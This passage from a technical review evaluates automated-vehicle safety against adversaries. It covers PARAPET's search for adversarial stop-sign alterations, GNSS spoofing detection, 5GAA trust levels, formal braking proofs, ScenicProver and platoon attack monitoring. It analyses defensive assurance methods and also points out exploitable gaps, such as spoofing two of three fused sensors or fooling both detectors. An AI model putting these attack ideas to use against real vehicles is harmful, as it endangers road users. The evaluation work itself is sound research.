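Their tool, PARAPET, uses these models to estimate the probability that a disturbance will cause a violation, rather than judging it by a single simulation. Its score *f(x)* falls below a threshold *ε* exactly when the probability that *x* is a counterexample exceeds a chosen level *δ*, so lower scores mean more effective disturbances. Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that observing a single failure is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a disturbance is effective, because an effective disturbance may not work every time, and something else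 may have caused the failure.

The search runs in a loop:

1. PARAPET chooses an alteration and simulates the car's approach.
2. It conditions the models on the recorded sensor readings to estimate how likely unsafe behaviour is.
3. It converts the result into a score.
4. Bayesian optimisation uses all the scores so far to choose the next alteration.

If the search succeeds, PARAPET returns the counterexamples. If it fails, PARAPET returns all the alterations it tried, with their recorded observations, and an estimate of how many attempts an adversary with a similar strategy would need.

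### The stop-sign study

Five parameters describe an altered sign: the strength of the pattern on its face, its height compared with a normal sign, and its rotation about three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). The adversary in the study uses a published attack on Faster R-CNN, an object detector from 2015. Anyone can obtain this detector, so the study assumes the adversary knows its parameters.

The protection's second detector is YOLOv3, from 2018. The researchers simulated 45 trajectories without an adversary, in different weather and road conditions, to learn how the detectors' outputs normally correlate. This sample is small and could miss a harmless condition that makes the detectors disagree. If such a condition occurs in 1 approach in 50, there is a 40% chance (0.98⁴⁵) that none of the 45 includes it. In that case, the protection might later classify it as an attack.

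The protection's model of an attack makes every degree of correlation between the detectors equally likely. This avoids guessing what the adversary will do, but it means the protection mainly detects unusual correlations and would probably miss an attack that leaves the correlation looking normal.

The score reflects several possible outcomes. A disturbance is most effective if the car doesn't recognise the sign and the protection raises no alert. It is moderately effective if the alert comes too late for the car to stop, or to stop without braking unsafely. It is mildly effective if it triggers an alert when the car would have stopped anyway, so the study also counts needless interventions. The score also favours alterations that people are less likely to notice.

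The scores are harder to interpret because they combine danger and conspicuousness in one number, so two alterations can get the same score for different reasons. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the scale. Under its definition, a conspicuous alteration should get a higher score because it is less useful to the adversary, yet the paper describes the penalty for conspicuousness as a slight downward trend.

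Where this protection raised an alert, the scores distinguished it from the trivial protection, which never raises one. The researchers then searched for disturbances that caused invalid behaviour, starting with 100 simulated trajectories and running 150 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, but found none. Each simulation took about an hour, for a total of more than ten days.

Molina-Markham and colleagues consider this an indication of how hard the protection is to defeat, but it is weak evidence. If 1% of the allowed alterations worked, 150 random trials would miss all of them 22% of the time. Bayesian optimisation should do better than random trials, but the study doesn't measure by how much. The hour per simulation is specific to their simulator, and an adversary who tested only the detectors on images could work much faster.

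A more serious gap in the search space was that no setting of the five parameters represented a pattern designed to fool both detectors. The protection relies on the detectors disagreeing, and the pattern on the sign was designed to fool only Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 is also freely available, so a capable adversary would take both into account.

The study also doesn't provide the measure of difficulty it proposes. To estimate how many attempts an adversary would need, an evaluator must know how much of the space a search has covered. Molina-Markham and colleagues name three kinds of coverage (of probabilities, disturbances and states) but leave all three to future work.

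### Three signs and a real car

The researchers then tested three alterations on a real car with a camera and a satellite receiver. They chose the ones with the lowest, average and highest scores in simulation, printed them to scale, and drove in an urban car park at midday under partly cloudy skies. They had set up the simulations to match this location.

| Alteration | Score in simulation | Score with the real car |
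|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Least effective | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking was the same in simulation and on the real car. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that disturbances that are effective in simulation are likely to be effective in practice. But three scores in random order would match the simulated ranking one time in six. The first two alterations differed by only 0.02 in simulation, while their scores rose by 0.14 and 0.17 on the real car. The paper gives one real-car score per alteration and doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated drives, so the order of the first two could be luck. There is better evidence that the third alteration is less effective than the other two.

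Both alterations that scored below 1.00 in simulation were less effective on the real car. The researchers mention inaccurate positioning and printing as possible causes of such differences. If the simulator generally exaggerates the effect of attacks, its results are conservative, but two alterations can't establish that. The paper gives no value for the threshold *ε*, so it is unclear how close a score of 0.68 is to a successful attack. No attack succeeded in simulation, so the drives couldn't test whether the simulator predicts a successful attack correctly.

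The average simulated score was only 0.02 above the lowest, which suggests that most alterations scored about the same. The protection may have handled them equally well, or the score may have given the search too little guidance.

Both detectors are now old, and an end-to-end driving system may not contain separate detectors to compare, so the results are weak evidence of how vulnerable current vehicles are. PARAPET's main contribution is its method, which requires evaluators to write down their assumptions about the adversary and the protection in a form that others can run and change.

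### Learned models of sensor errors

Molina-Markham and colleagues wrote their assumptions about the detectors largely by hand. Later work has trained generative models to produce realistic errors. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, 2024) used such a model to test a planner that had learned to drive by imitation. Randomly chosen errors test how the planner copes with ordinary perception mistakes. When a search chose the errors instead, the planner's collision rate rose by up to 85%, even though the errors remained plausible for a real detector. Many of the failures involved sudden braking or acceleration, including in stationary traffic.

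Kochenderfer (2025) describes a model that generates only the sensor noise that leads to a collision at a four-way junction, given the position and speed of another vehicle, which amounts to conditioning on a crash. The original model takes 1,000 steps to generate a sequence of noise, but a one-step version is fast enough to help a planner choose safer actions.

These models start with errors that have already reached the planner. To draw conclusions about an attack, an evaluator must still show that an adversary could cause those errors, for example by altering something at the roadside.

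### The trust engine for satellite positioning

Before PARAPET, Molina-Markham and his MITRE colleague Joseph Rushanan applied probabilistic programs to satellite navigation. A spoofing attack broadcasts false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Inside GNSS's *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Trust Inference Engine* presents their system, PNTTING, which estimates how much to trust a calculated position.

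One of their examples compares the position with a map. If the calculated height doesn't match the terrain, the integrity score drops to around 0.5. It falls below 0.2 only if the position is also away from any road. In their test, the false positions stayed on the road, so they passed that check. An adversary has good reason to choose a plausible road, so passing the road check is weak evidence that there is no careful attack.

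Another example combines five measurements, including signal power, changes in position and the behaviour of the receiver's clock. The program covers three possibilities: no attack, an attack on position and speed, and an attack on time. For each, it specifies what the measurements would probably look like. Conditioning on the actual measurements then gives the probability of each, as conditioning on the disagreement between detectors did in the stop-sign program.

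The most instructive case was an attack on a stationary receiver. Noise normally makes such a receiver's calculated position shift a little from one reading to the next. A simple monitor raises an alarm if the shift exceeds a threshold, so it would have missed this attack, which made the shifts abnormally small. PNTTING's monitor instead estimates how probable it is that the last few shifts came from the usual distribution. If only 1% of normal shifts are as small as those in the attack, and shifts are independent, the chance of four in a row is 1 in 100 million, so the monitor flags the readings as suspicious even though the position seems unusually steady.

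A second threshold for shifts that are too small would also have caught this attack, if an engineer had thought of adding one. With the probabilistic monitor, nobody has to anticipate in which direction an attack will be abnormal. But an adversary who knows the usual distribution could imitate its noise while slowly moving the position. Molina-Markham and Rushanan suggest looking at 10, 50 or more readings to catch slow attacks. At one reading a second, a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 750 m while collecting 50 readings.

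PNTTING is intended for evaluators to use when assessing a receiver before anyone relies on it, and for the receiver to use while in operation. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Models for Assured Position, Navigation, and Timing* (2018), proposes positioning systems that keep working during an attack. It uses open-universe models, which don't fix in advance which objects exist, so they can allow for a transmitter that isn't on any list of satellites.

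*Systems and methods for satellite-based navigation* (Molina-Markham, 2022), a MITRE patent, describes how this could work on board a vehicle. The system calculates several positions, each from a different set of satellite measurements, and checks them against maps or other sensors. It then uses the position with the highest trust rating and reduces the influence of suspicious signals on later calculations. The grant of a patent isn't evidence that the design withstands attacks.

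According to Inside GNSS, PNTTING's developers had so far used prepared test scenarios, and still had to integrate it with a receiver before it could run in real time. They also wanted more realistic test data and better models of how the monitors depend on one another. This dependence matters, as it does for successive camera frames, because one cause, such as a tall building, can disturb both the signal power and the position. Counting the two disturbances as independent evidence would then exaggerate the probability of an attack.

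Using one model both to evaluate a vehicle and to protect it on the road saves work, but any error in the model then affects both uses. If the model wrongly assumes that attacks make detectors disagree, the protection will miss an attack that keeps them in agreement, and an evaluation based on the same assumption may not reveal the problem. The evaluator should therefore score the protection against the simulator's record of what happened, and vary the assumptions about the adversary.

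### 5GAA's trustworthiness levels

Cars can also receive information from one another. A digital signature can show who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the connected-vehicle industry association 5GAA, proposes a way to decide when a car should act on such a message. In its example, a car receives a warning of emergency braking from a vehicle ahead and must decide whether to brake automatically.

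The framework uses subjective logic, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of positive evidence and *s* pieces of negative evidence, the example uses:

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),  *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*),  *u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*W* is a constant, usually 2, that determines how much evidence it takes to reduce uncertainty. The claim's probability, as a single number, is *b* + *au*. The base rate *a* is usually 0.5, so a claim with no evidence gets a probability of 50%.

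In the example, the receiving car checks the sender's data in three ways. Two checks succeed and one fails, which gives a belief of 2/5. The sender also rates its own sensor as fully trustworthy, but the receiving car discounts this rating because it has only one piece of evidence that the sender is trustworthy. It then combines the two opinions into what 5GAA calls the actual trustworthiness level and compares that level with the required one.

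| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving car's own checks | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sender's assurance, after discounting | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Combined (actual level) | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Required level | at least 0.52 | at most 0.175 | at most 0.40 |

The combined opinion meets all three requirements, so the car may brake. But this result depends on the base rate. One piece of evidence gives a belief of 0.33 that the sender is trustworthy. With a base rate of 0.5, discounting adds half of the remaining uncertainty, which raises this to about 0.66. If the base rate were zero, the combined belief would be 0.50, and the car would have to disregard the warning. The base rate of 0.5 is a convention and doesn't come from data on how often vehicles send false messages, so the framework doesn't solve the problem of priors. 5GAA also acknowledges that nobody has settled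 how to choose *W*.

The required level comes from a risk assessment that manufacturers already carry out, which makes the framework easier to adopt. The minimum belief rises with the risk, and the maximum disbelief falls as the consequences become more serious. The limit on uncertainty depends on how well the car can detect incidents and how rigorous its development has to be. According to 5GAA, the CONNECT research project thoroughly validated this method for security, but its use for safety is experimental.

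5GAA calculated the thresholds in the table for the car's own sensor data. It calculated much weaker thresholds for the integrity of messages from other vehicles: belief of at least 0.4, disbelief of at most 0.7 and uncertainty of at most 0.6. It justifies these by arguing that the car relies mainly on its own sensors. Under these weaker thresholds, a warning would pass even if two of the receiving car's three checks had failed. The example of graded braking also seems to contain a mix-up, because it allows full braking when one check has failed but only half braking when none has.

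Molina-Markham and colleagues' models and 5GAA's framework differ most in how they weigh evidence. In a generative program, an observation counts for more if it is much more common during attacks than otherwise. In 5GAA's basic formula, every check counts equally, so a routine test for transmission errors carries as much weight as proof that nobody has tampered with the sender's software. Engineers can add weights, but they then need the same kind of information as a generative program. The framework can also average opinions that depend on one another, so that repeating the same evidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

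5GAA prefers subjective logic partly because it considers Bayesian methods poor at handling conflicting reports from several sources. A generative program can represent a dishonest vehicle by adding one random choice, but engineers must specify how likely a vehicle is to be dishonest and how it would lie. Subjective logic lets them start without this information and shows how much evidence is missing.

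The framework assesses messages while the car is driving and doesn't search for attacks. An evaluator could treat the framework as the protection in a tool like PARAPET and search for false messages that meet the required level. An adversary who controls the sending car without changing its software, for instance by feeding its sensors false signals, might pass every integrity check in 5GAA's example.

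## What can be proved, and from which assumptions?

A search tests some of the disturbances that a threat model allows, and a probabilistic model assigns probabilities to them. A proof can cover infinitely many disturbances, but only where its assumptions hold. For an automated vehicle, these include assumptions about how well the brakes work and how early the sensors report a hazard, and an adversary can make some of them false.

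### A braking proof with an invariant

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) proves that, under one design for driving within a lane, the vehicle never passes a critical position, such as a stop line or the back of a vehicle ahead. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

Their design has two controllers. The nominal controller, which could be a neural network, requests an acceleration. A much simpler safety controller either passes the request through or brakes as hard as the car can. The model allows the nominal controller to request any acceleration within set limits, so the proof holds for any software in that role.

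Let *d* be the distance to the critical position, *v* the speed, *b* the hardest braking, *A* the highest acceleration the nominal controller may request and *T* the longest time between decisions. The safety controller passes on a request only if

*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car covers if it accelerates as hard as allowed until the next decision. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop. For a car at 15 m/s with *b* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the total is 24.6 m.

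The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the control loop runs. Here it is *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*, which means that the car can still stop in time. KeYmaera X checks three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start, which the model assumes.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, it holds throughout that pass. When the safety controller passes on a request, the test above has already left enough room to stop. When it brakes, *d* and *v*²/2*b* both shrink at the rate *v*, so *d* can't become the smaller of the two.
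3. The invariant implies safety. At the critical position *d* is zero, so *v* must be zero too.

The car is therefore safe after any number of passes. Because *b*, *A* and *T* are symbols, one proof covers all their positive values.

The researchers also wanted a less cautious controller that uses the requested acceleration instead of the maximum. Simply replacing *A* with the requested value is unsafe. Suppose a car is moving at 1 m/s, the nominal controller requests gentle braking at 2 m/s², and decisions are one second apart. The formula gives 1 − 1 + (−1)²/10 = 0.1 m, but the car needs 0.25 m to stop at that rate. This happens because the car stops halfway through the interval, but the formula treats it as reversing for the other half. Selvaraj and colleagues corrected the formula and proved that the new controller never intervenes earlier than the cautious one, whatever the parameter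 values.

They also found that a small change to the model would have hidden the mistake. If the model had considered only the moments exactly *T* after each decision, the faulty formula would have been provable. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) presents ways to find such modelling errors, which can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe.

Under adversarial conditions, the assumption about the critical position matters most. The critical position may change at any moment, but the model excludes every run in which it appears closer than the braking distance, *v*²/2*b*, which is 22.5 m for the car at 15 m/s. If an altered stop sign delays recognition until the car is 20 m away, the car runs the sign, but the theorem remains true because it doesn't cover that case. Selvaraj and colleagues turn the assumption into a requirement on the component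 that supplies the critical position. They also assume that the car never rolls backwards and that its brakes follow commands exactly. The logic can represent delays and disturbances, but finding an invariant then becomes harder.

### Reachable states and games

Reachability analysis calculates every state that the allowed disturbances can lead to. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s recognises the stop sign 30 to 35 m before the line, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². It then stops safely, between 0.5 m and about 10 m before the line, for every combination of values in these ranges, including those nobody simulated. If an adversary can delay recognition until 28 m, the car may stop up to 1.5 m beyond the line.

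With realistic models, tools usually can't calculate the exact set of states the car can reach, so they enclose it in a larger set with a simpler shape. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the car is safe. If it contains one, the car may still be safe, because the unsafe state may lie in the part the tool added.

A car can also use reachability while driving. It predicts everywhere other road users could be in the next few seconds and rejects plans that cross those areas. Selvaraj and colleagues consider the heavy computation a notable shortcoming of this approach, although researchers have reduced the amount needed. The predictions also start from the sensors' position data, which an adversary may have falsified.

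Differential games treat the car and its opponent as players who both respond to the situation. A version with separate time steps is easier to follow. Let *z* be the state, *u* the car's command, *w* the opponent's action, *f* the function that gives the next state, and *m(z)* the margin in state *z*. At the last step, the value *V(z)* is simply *m(z)*. Working backwards, a program calculates

*V*ₖ(*z*) = min { *m*(*z*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*z*, *u*, *w*)) }

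For each command, the program finds the opponent's most damaging reply and then chooses the command that leaves the largest margin. If *V*₀(*z*) ≥ 0, the car can stay safe from state *z* whatever the opponent does within its limits. The calculation assumes that the opponent sees the car's command before replying, which favours the opponent and so makes the guarantee stronger. Reachability analysis usually checks a controller that engineers have already chosen, whereas solving the game determines whether any controller could succeed.

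The main obstacle is the number of states. With 100 values each for the gap and the speeds of two cars in one lane, there are a million states. If the cars can also steer, the program needs two coordinates for their relative position, a relative heading and two speeds, which makes ten billion states. Camera images have far too many values for this method. The opponent's limits also remain an assumption, as they do in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

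### Contracts for the stop sign

Contracts divide a proof among the car's components. In the stop-sign example, they could be:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The sign is unaltered and in clear view | Reports the sign at least 27 m before the line |
| Planner | Perception reports the sign by 27 m, and the car is travelling at no more than 15 m/s | Commands full braking within 0.3 seconds |
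| Brakes | The road is dry and the planner commands full braking | Slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |

At 15 m/s the car needs 27 m to stop, so if all three guarantees hold, it stops in time. Engineers can prove that the planner meets its contract if its code is simple, and they can measure the brakes on a test track. No comparable proof exists for perception, which relies on a neural network that has to recognise signs in every possible image.

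An altered sign doesn't violate the perception contract, because the contract applies only when its assumption is true. The car can therefore run the sign even though every component has satisfied its contract. Removing the words "the sign is unaltered" would make the contract useful against an adversary, but much harder to satisfy.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, wrote contracts for the InterFuser autopilot on a simulated motorway. They used a formal tool to check that the component contracts together rule out a collision with a vehicle ahead, and then monitored each contract in simulation. This let them identify the component responsible for a crash and component failures that could have caused one but didn't.

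The contracts contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. To calculate braking distance, the researchers assume a maximum deceleration of 4.6 m/s², an average they "eyeballed" from the literature. Their perception contract is supposed to limit position errors to 2 m, but the published formula limits only errors that make a vehicle ahead seem too close. An attack that makes the vehicle seem 50 m further away would satisfy the formula, even though such an error delays braking.

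### ScenicProver's emergency-braking study

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine proofs, tests and assumptions into one probability. Their tool works in four steps:

1. Engineers describe the traffic and weather in a Scenic program, and the vehicle as components with declared inputs and outputs.
2. They write contracts for the components in temporal logic.
3. They support each contract with a proof, simulated tests or a stated assumption. For a proof, ScenicProver generates the theorem and the proof assistant Lean 4 checks the engineers' proof. For tests, it calculates a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence level.
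4. ScenicProver combines the results and produces an assurance case that lists the evidence for each claim.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold together with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failure. This bound is valid even if the same cause makes both components fail. The combined confidence level is the product of the individual levels, but this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent.

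Vin and colleagues applied this to a simplified emergency-braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. The car starts from a standstill, and neither vehicle exceeds 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h). The car has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings.

| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed from the manufacturer |
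| The laser is accurate to 0.1 m if there is no rain or snow | Assumed from the manufacturer |
| The filter outputs the median of the three readings | Proved in Lean |
| The combined reading is accurate to 0.1 m in all other conditions | Tested in simulation |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |
| The safety filter brakes fully if the measured distance is too short | Proved in Lean |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each step | Assumed to hold with 99% probability |

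If both the radar and the laser are accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The conditions for both sensors hold in about 35% of the modelled situations. ScenicProver can check these conditions from the width of the vehicle and the weather at the start, so it counts the runs that meet them as successes without simulating them and uses all its testing time on the other 65%.

The researchers compared this with an analysis that ignored the sensor guarantees. Each had eight hours for testing.

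| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted, excluding rejected ones | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs with inaccurate perception | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The bounds for the whole system have a confidence level of 99.8%. Each is 1 percentage point below the bound for perception because braking may fail 1% of the time. Vin and colleagues report that the analysis with sensor guarantees reached a better bound in 15 minutes than the other analysis did in eight hours.

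The comparison measures the benefit of the sensor guarantees, not of dividing the system into components. The paper describes it as a comparison with testing the whole system, but the assurance cases in the appendix show that the analysis without sensor guarantees tested only perception and relied on the same proofs and assumptions for everything else.

The two analyses should also have found similar failure rates, because both check the same perception contract in the same modelled traffic. But perception failed in 6.1% of runs without the guarantees and, counting the unsimulated runs as successes, in 3.6% with them. The difference is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated radar and laser sometimes break their guarantees, in which case the second analysis counted some failures as successes, or perhaps the two analyses differed in a way the paper doesn't describe. If the failure rates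 had been equal, the additional runs would have raised the bound by only a fraction of a percentage point.

The paper's other study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, is more convincing. Its comparison did include tests of the whole system, and neither analysis found a failure. The proof covered 53% of situations, and after eight hours the lower bound was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for whole-system testing. This roughly halves the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

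Proofs are also getting faster to write. The researchers spent significant time writing the emergency-braking proofs by hand, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean rejects incorrect proofs whoever writes them, but it can't check whether a sensor guarantee is true.

### The same argument under attack

Suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, the radar reads 20.05 m and the laser reads 19.95 m. Even if an attacker makes the camera read 60 m, the median of the three readings stays between 19.95 m and 20.05 m. If the attacker also makes the radar read 60 m, the median is 60 m and the car doesn't brake.

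The sensor guarantees depend only on natural conditions. The argument relies on the radar and laser being accurate on a clear day behind a wide vehicle, although an attacker could send either of them a false signal. Such a signal would make the premise of the median theorem false, even though the theorem itself would still be correct. Tests might have revealed the problem, but ScenicProver doesn't simulate these attacks.

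An evaluator could also assume that the adversary can falsify only one sensor. This isn't enough to restore the proof, because if the adversary falsifies the radar, only the laser still has a guarantee, although the camera may also be accurate. To tolerate one falsified sensor, the median needs three sensors with guarantees, all operating within their stated conditions. With five such sensors, it could tolerate two falsified sensors.

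The 94.59% probability also applies only to the traffic and weather in the Scenic program, and an adversary can choose the worst of these conditions. Perception failed in 5.4% of the simulated runs. If all the failures occurred in a tenth of those runs, for example behind narrow vehicles in snow, the failure rate there would be 54%. An adversary could exploit this by driving a narrow vehicle when it snows, without falsifying any signals.

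### Certified robustness for perception

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network gives the same answer for a particular image after any change up to a stated size. Randomised smoothing can provide one for networks of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each one, and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the network answers "stop sign" for a share *p* of the noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. The most common answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

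*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values, which range from 0 to 1. If *σ* is 0.25 and *p* is 97.7%, then *R* is 0.5. The proof works because a small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change many of the answers. Programs estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

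More noise can protect against larger changes, but it makes images harder to recognise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter measured this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with noise of *σ* = 0.25 and 44% with *σ* = 1. For changes of up to 0.5, they could certify a correct answer for 49% of images.

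Denoised smoothing removes most of the noise before the network sees the image, so engineers can use an existing classifier without retraining it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). This raised the share of images with a correct certified answer to 71%, a large improvement that still left 29% without one.

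A change of 0.5 is also very small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so spreading the change evenly would alter each value by about a third of a brightness level, on the usual scale of 256 levels. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and alters their values by half the scale makes a change of about 17, or 35 times the limit. These certificates are therefore relevant to an adversary who can slightly alter the digital image inside the car, but not to one who puts a sticker on a sign. Other methods certify against patches of limited size, often by classifying copies of the image with different areas covered.

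Certificates for single images don't establish the perception contract either. The contract requires the car to find the sign in the scene and recognise it by 27 m. An evaluator can certify recorded images from many approaches to the sign, but those certificates don't cover the new images that the next approach will produce.

### FORESEEN's checks on a vehicle platoon

If an adversary can break an assumption, the car needs to detect the break. The Italian research project FORESEEN used model checking to look for signs of attack in a platoon, a line of vehicles that share data to follow one another closely. The simulated platoon had a leader and two followers. The attacks falsified the sensor data of the leader or the first follower, or altered the first follower's acceleration commands.

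FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.1* (2026) explains the method. A program converts each recorded trace into labels, such as "low" or "critically low" for the distance between two cars, and builds an automaton from them. A model checker then tests whether the automaton satisfies a property, for example that the distance never stays low for two seconds. The researchers found suitable properties by comparing traces with and without an attack.

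Model checking normally covers every behaviour that a model allows, but each of these automata represents a single recorded run. One example in FORESEEN's *Deliverable D5.2* (2026) has 5,884 states and 5,883 transitions, which form a single chain from the first state to the last. The results therefore measure how well the properties detect attacks, but don't prove that the platoon can withstand them.

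| Alarm condition for the first follower | Alarms in 1,056 attacked runs | False alarms in 96 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Radar distance low for 2 seconds | 781 (74%) | 38 (40%) |
| Radar distance low for 3 seconds, with strong acceleration in the second half | 756 (72%) | 33 (34%) |
| Radar distance critically low for 2 seconds | 536 (51%) | 1 (1%) |
| Radar distance critically low for 3 seconds, with strong acceleration in the second half | 524 (50%) | 0 |

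FORESEEN ranks the first condition as the best, partly because fewer than 5% of its alarms were false. But the data contain 11 attacked runs for every normal one. If only 1 drive in 100 were under attack, about 98% of that condition's alarms would be false. The conditions that use critically low distances miss about half the attacks but would be far more practical. The deliverable also reports figures for communication through a roadside server and directly between vehicles that are identical to the last decimal place, so one set may be a copying error.

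Detection depended heavily on which follower's radar distance was used. When a slow oscillation falsified the first follower's sensor data, that car's radar distance stayed low for two seconds in 37.5% of runs, slightly less often than without an attack. The second follower's radar distance stayed low that long in every run, probably because that car was responding to the false data from the car in front.

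An alarm can also come too late. In one example, the attack began after about 60 seconds, but it took until 138 seconds into the run for the distance to have been critically low for two seconds. The researchers excluded snow and ice because the platoon was unstable there even without an attack. It was stable on dry and wet roads, but they studied only dry ones to examine these more thoroughly. They also did not attack the radar. An adversary who could falsify the radar readings as well might keep the recorded distance normal while the real gap closed.

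## What number should express the assurance?

A search returns the lowest margin it found, a probabilistic model returns a chance of failure, and a proof returns a theorem with a list of assumptions. People deciding whether a car is good enough will usually want a single number. The four main candidates for that number can rank the same two cars differently.

| Number | What it measures | How an evaluator obtains it |
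|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure, with a confidence bound | How often the car violates the safety property when disturbances follow a stated distribution | Draw independent tests from the distribution and count the violations |
| Worst-case margin | How close the most damaging allowed disturbance brings the car to a violation | Search for the lowest margin, or prove a limit below which it can't fall |
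| Coverage | How much of the disturbance space the tests have visited | Divide the space into parts and count those that contain a test |
| Expected effort | How many attempts, or how much time or money, an adversary needs | Simulate adversaries and record what they spend before their first success |

### Failures per run

Suppose a car fails with probability *r* in each run. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *r* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For 150 runs, the upper limit on *r* is 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

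The 2% is an upper bound on the car's failure rate. The 95% is the confidence level, which allows for the chance that the tests drawn happened to miss the failures. If the true failure rate were above 2%, fewer than 1 in 20 evaluators would get 150 runs without a failure. ScenicProver's bounds for tested components also combine a probability with a confidence level.

Confirming a low failure rate takes many test runs. Human drivers on US highways have one accident per 479,000 miles, according to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). An automated car would have to drive about 1.4 million miles without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its accident rate is no higher. After a software update, it might have to drive those miles again.

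The bound assumes that every run is drawn independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to runs chosen by an optimiser, such as PARAPET's 150 rounds of Bayesian optimisation. An optimiser chooses each disturbance based on earlier results. It may use 100 runs to test near-copies of one alteration, or it may test far more dangerous disturbances than random sampling would. A clean result could therefore be weaker or stronger evidence than a clean result from 150 random runs.

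Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much the choice of disturbances affects the collision rate. They tested a commercial planner for automated trucks in simulation. Another vehicle cut in, and the researchers added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. With random errors, 2,000 runs produced no collisions, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure probability. When adaptive stress testing chose the errors, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision. The bound holds only for errors that follow the assumed distribution, so the two results are consistent.

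Warner and colleagues treated that distribution as an upper limit on the errors of the truck's perception system. A sensor that meets the requirement should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. But this reasoning doesn't cover an adversary who can cause larger errors than the specification allows.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one missed detection may do no harm, while a series of them as the vehicle approaches an obstacle can cause a collision. They propose limiting how often hazardous patterns of errors occur, such as failing to detect the obstacle for a certain total time.

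### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At a failure rate of 2%, the limit from 150 clean runs, the chance is 87%. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate per attempt would have to be below about 1 in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 clean runs.

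Real attempts are often not independent. If the detector reliably recognises a particular altered sign, the hundredth attempt with that sign will fail like the first. If the alteration reliably defeats the detector, the next hundred cars with the same software may all run the sign.

### Lower failure rate, weaker security

Suppose a stop sign can be altered in 10,000 ways, all equally likely in random tests, and a manufacturer must choose between two protections. The numbers are invented.

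| | Protection A | Protection B |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations that defeat it | 200, scattered without a pattern | 50, all with the steepest tilt and heaviest covering |
| Average failure rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that 150 random tests find no failure | 5% | 47% |
| Attempts needed by an adversary who starts with the strongest alteration | About 50 on average | 1 |

Protection B has a quarter of A's failure rate and is much more likely to complete a random test without a failure. B would be the better choice if dirt and storm damage were the only threats. But an adversary who guesses that strong alterations work best defeats B at the first attempt, while the same guess doesn't help against A because A's failures have no pattern.

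B's failures are also easier to exploit, because the adversary doesn't need to be precise. A slightly different alteration will usually still defeat B, but near one of A's scattered failures, a slightly different alteration works only about 2% of the time. B may be easier to repair, though, because 50 neighbouring failures probably have the same cause.

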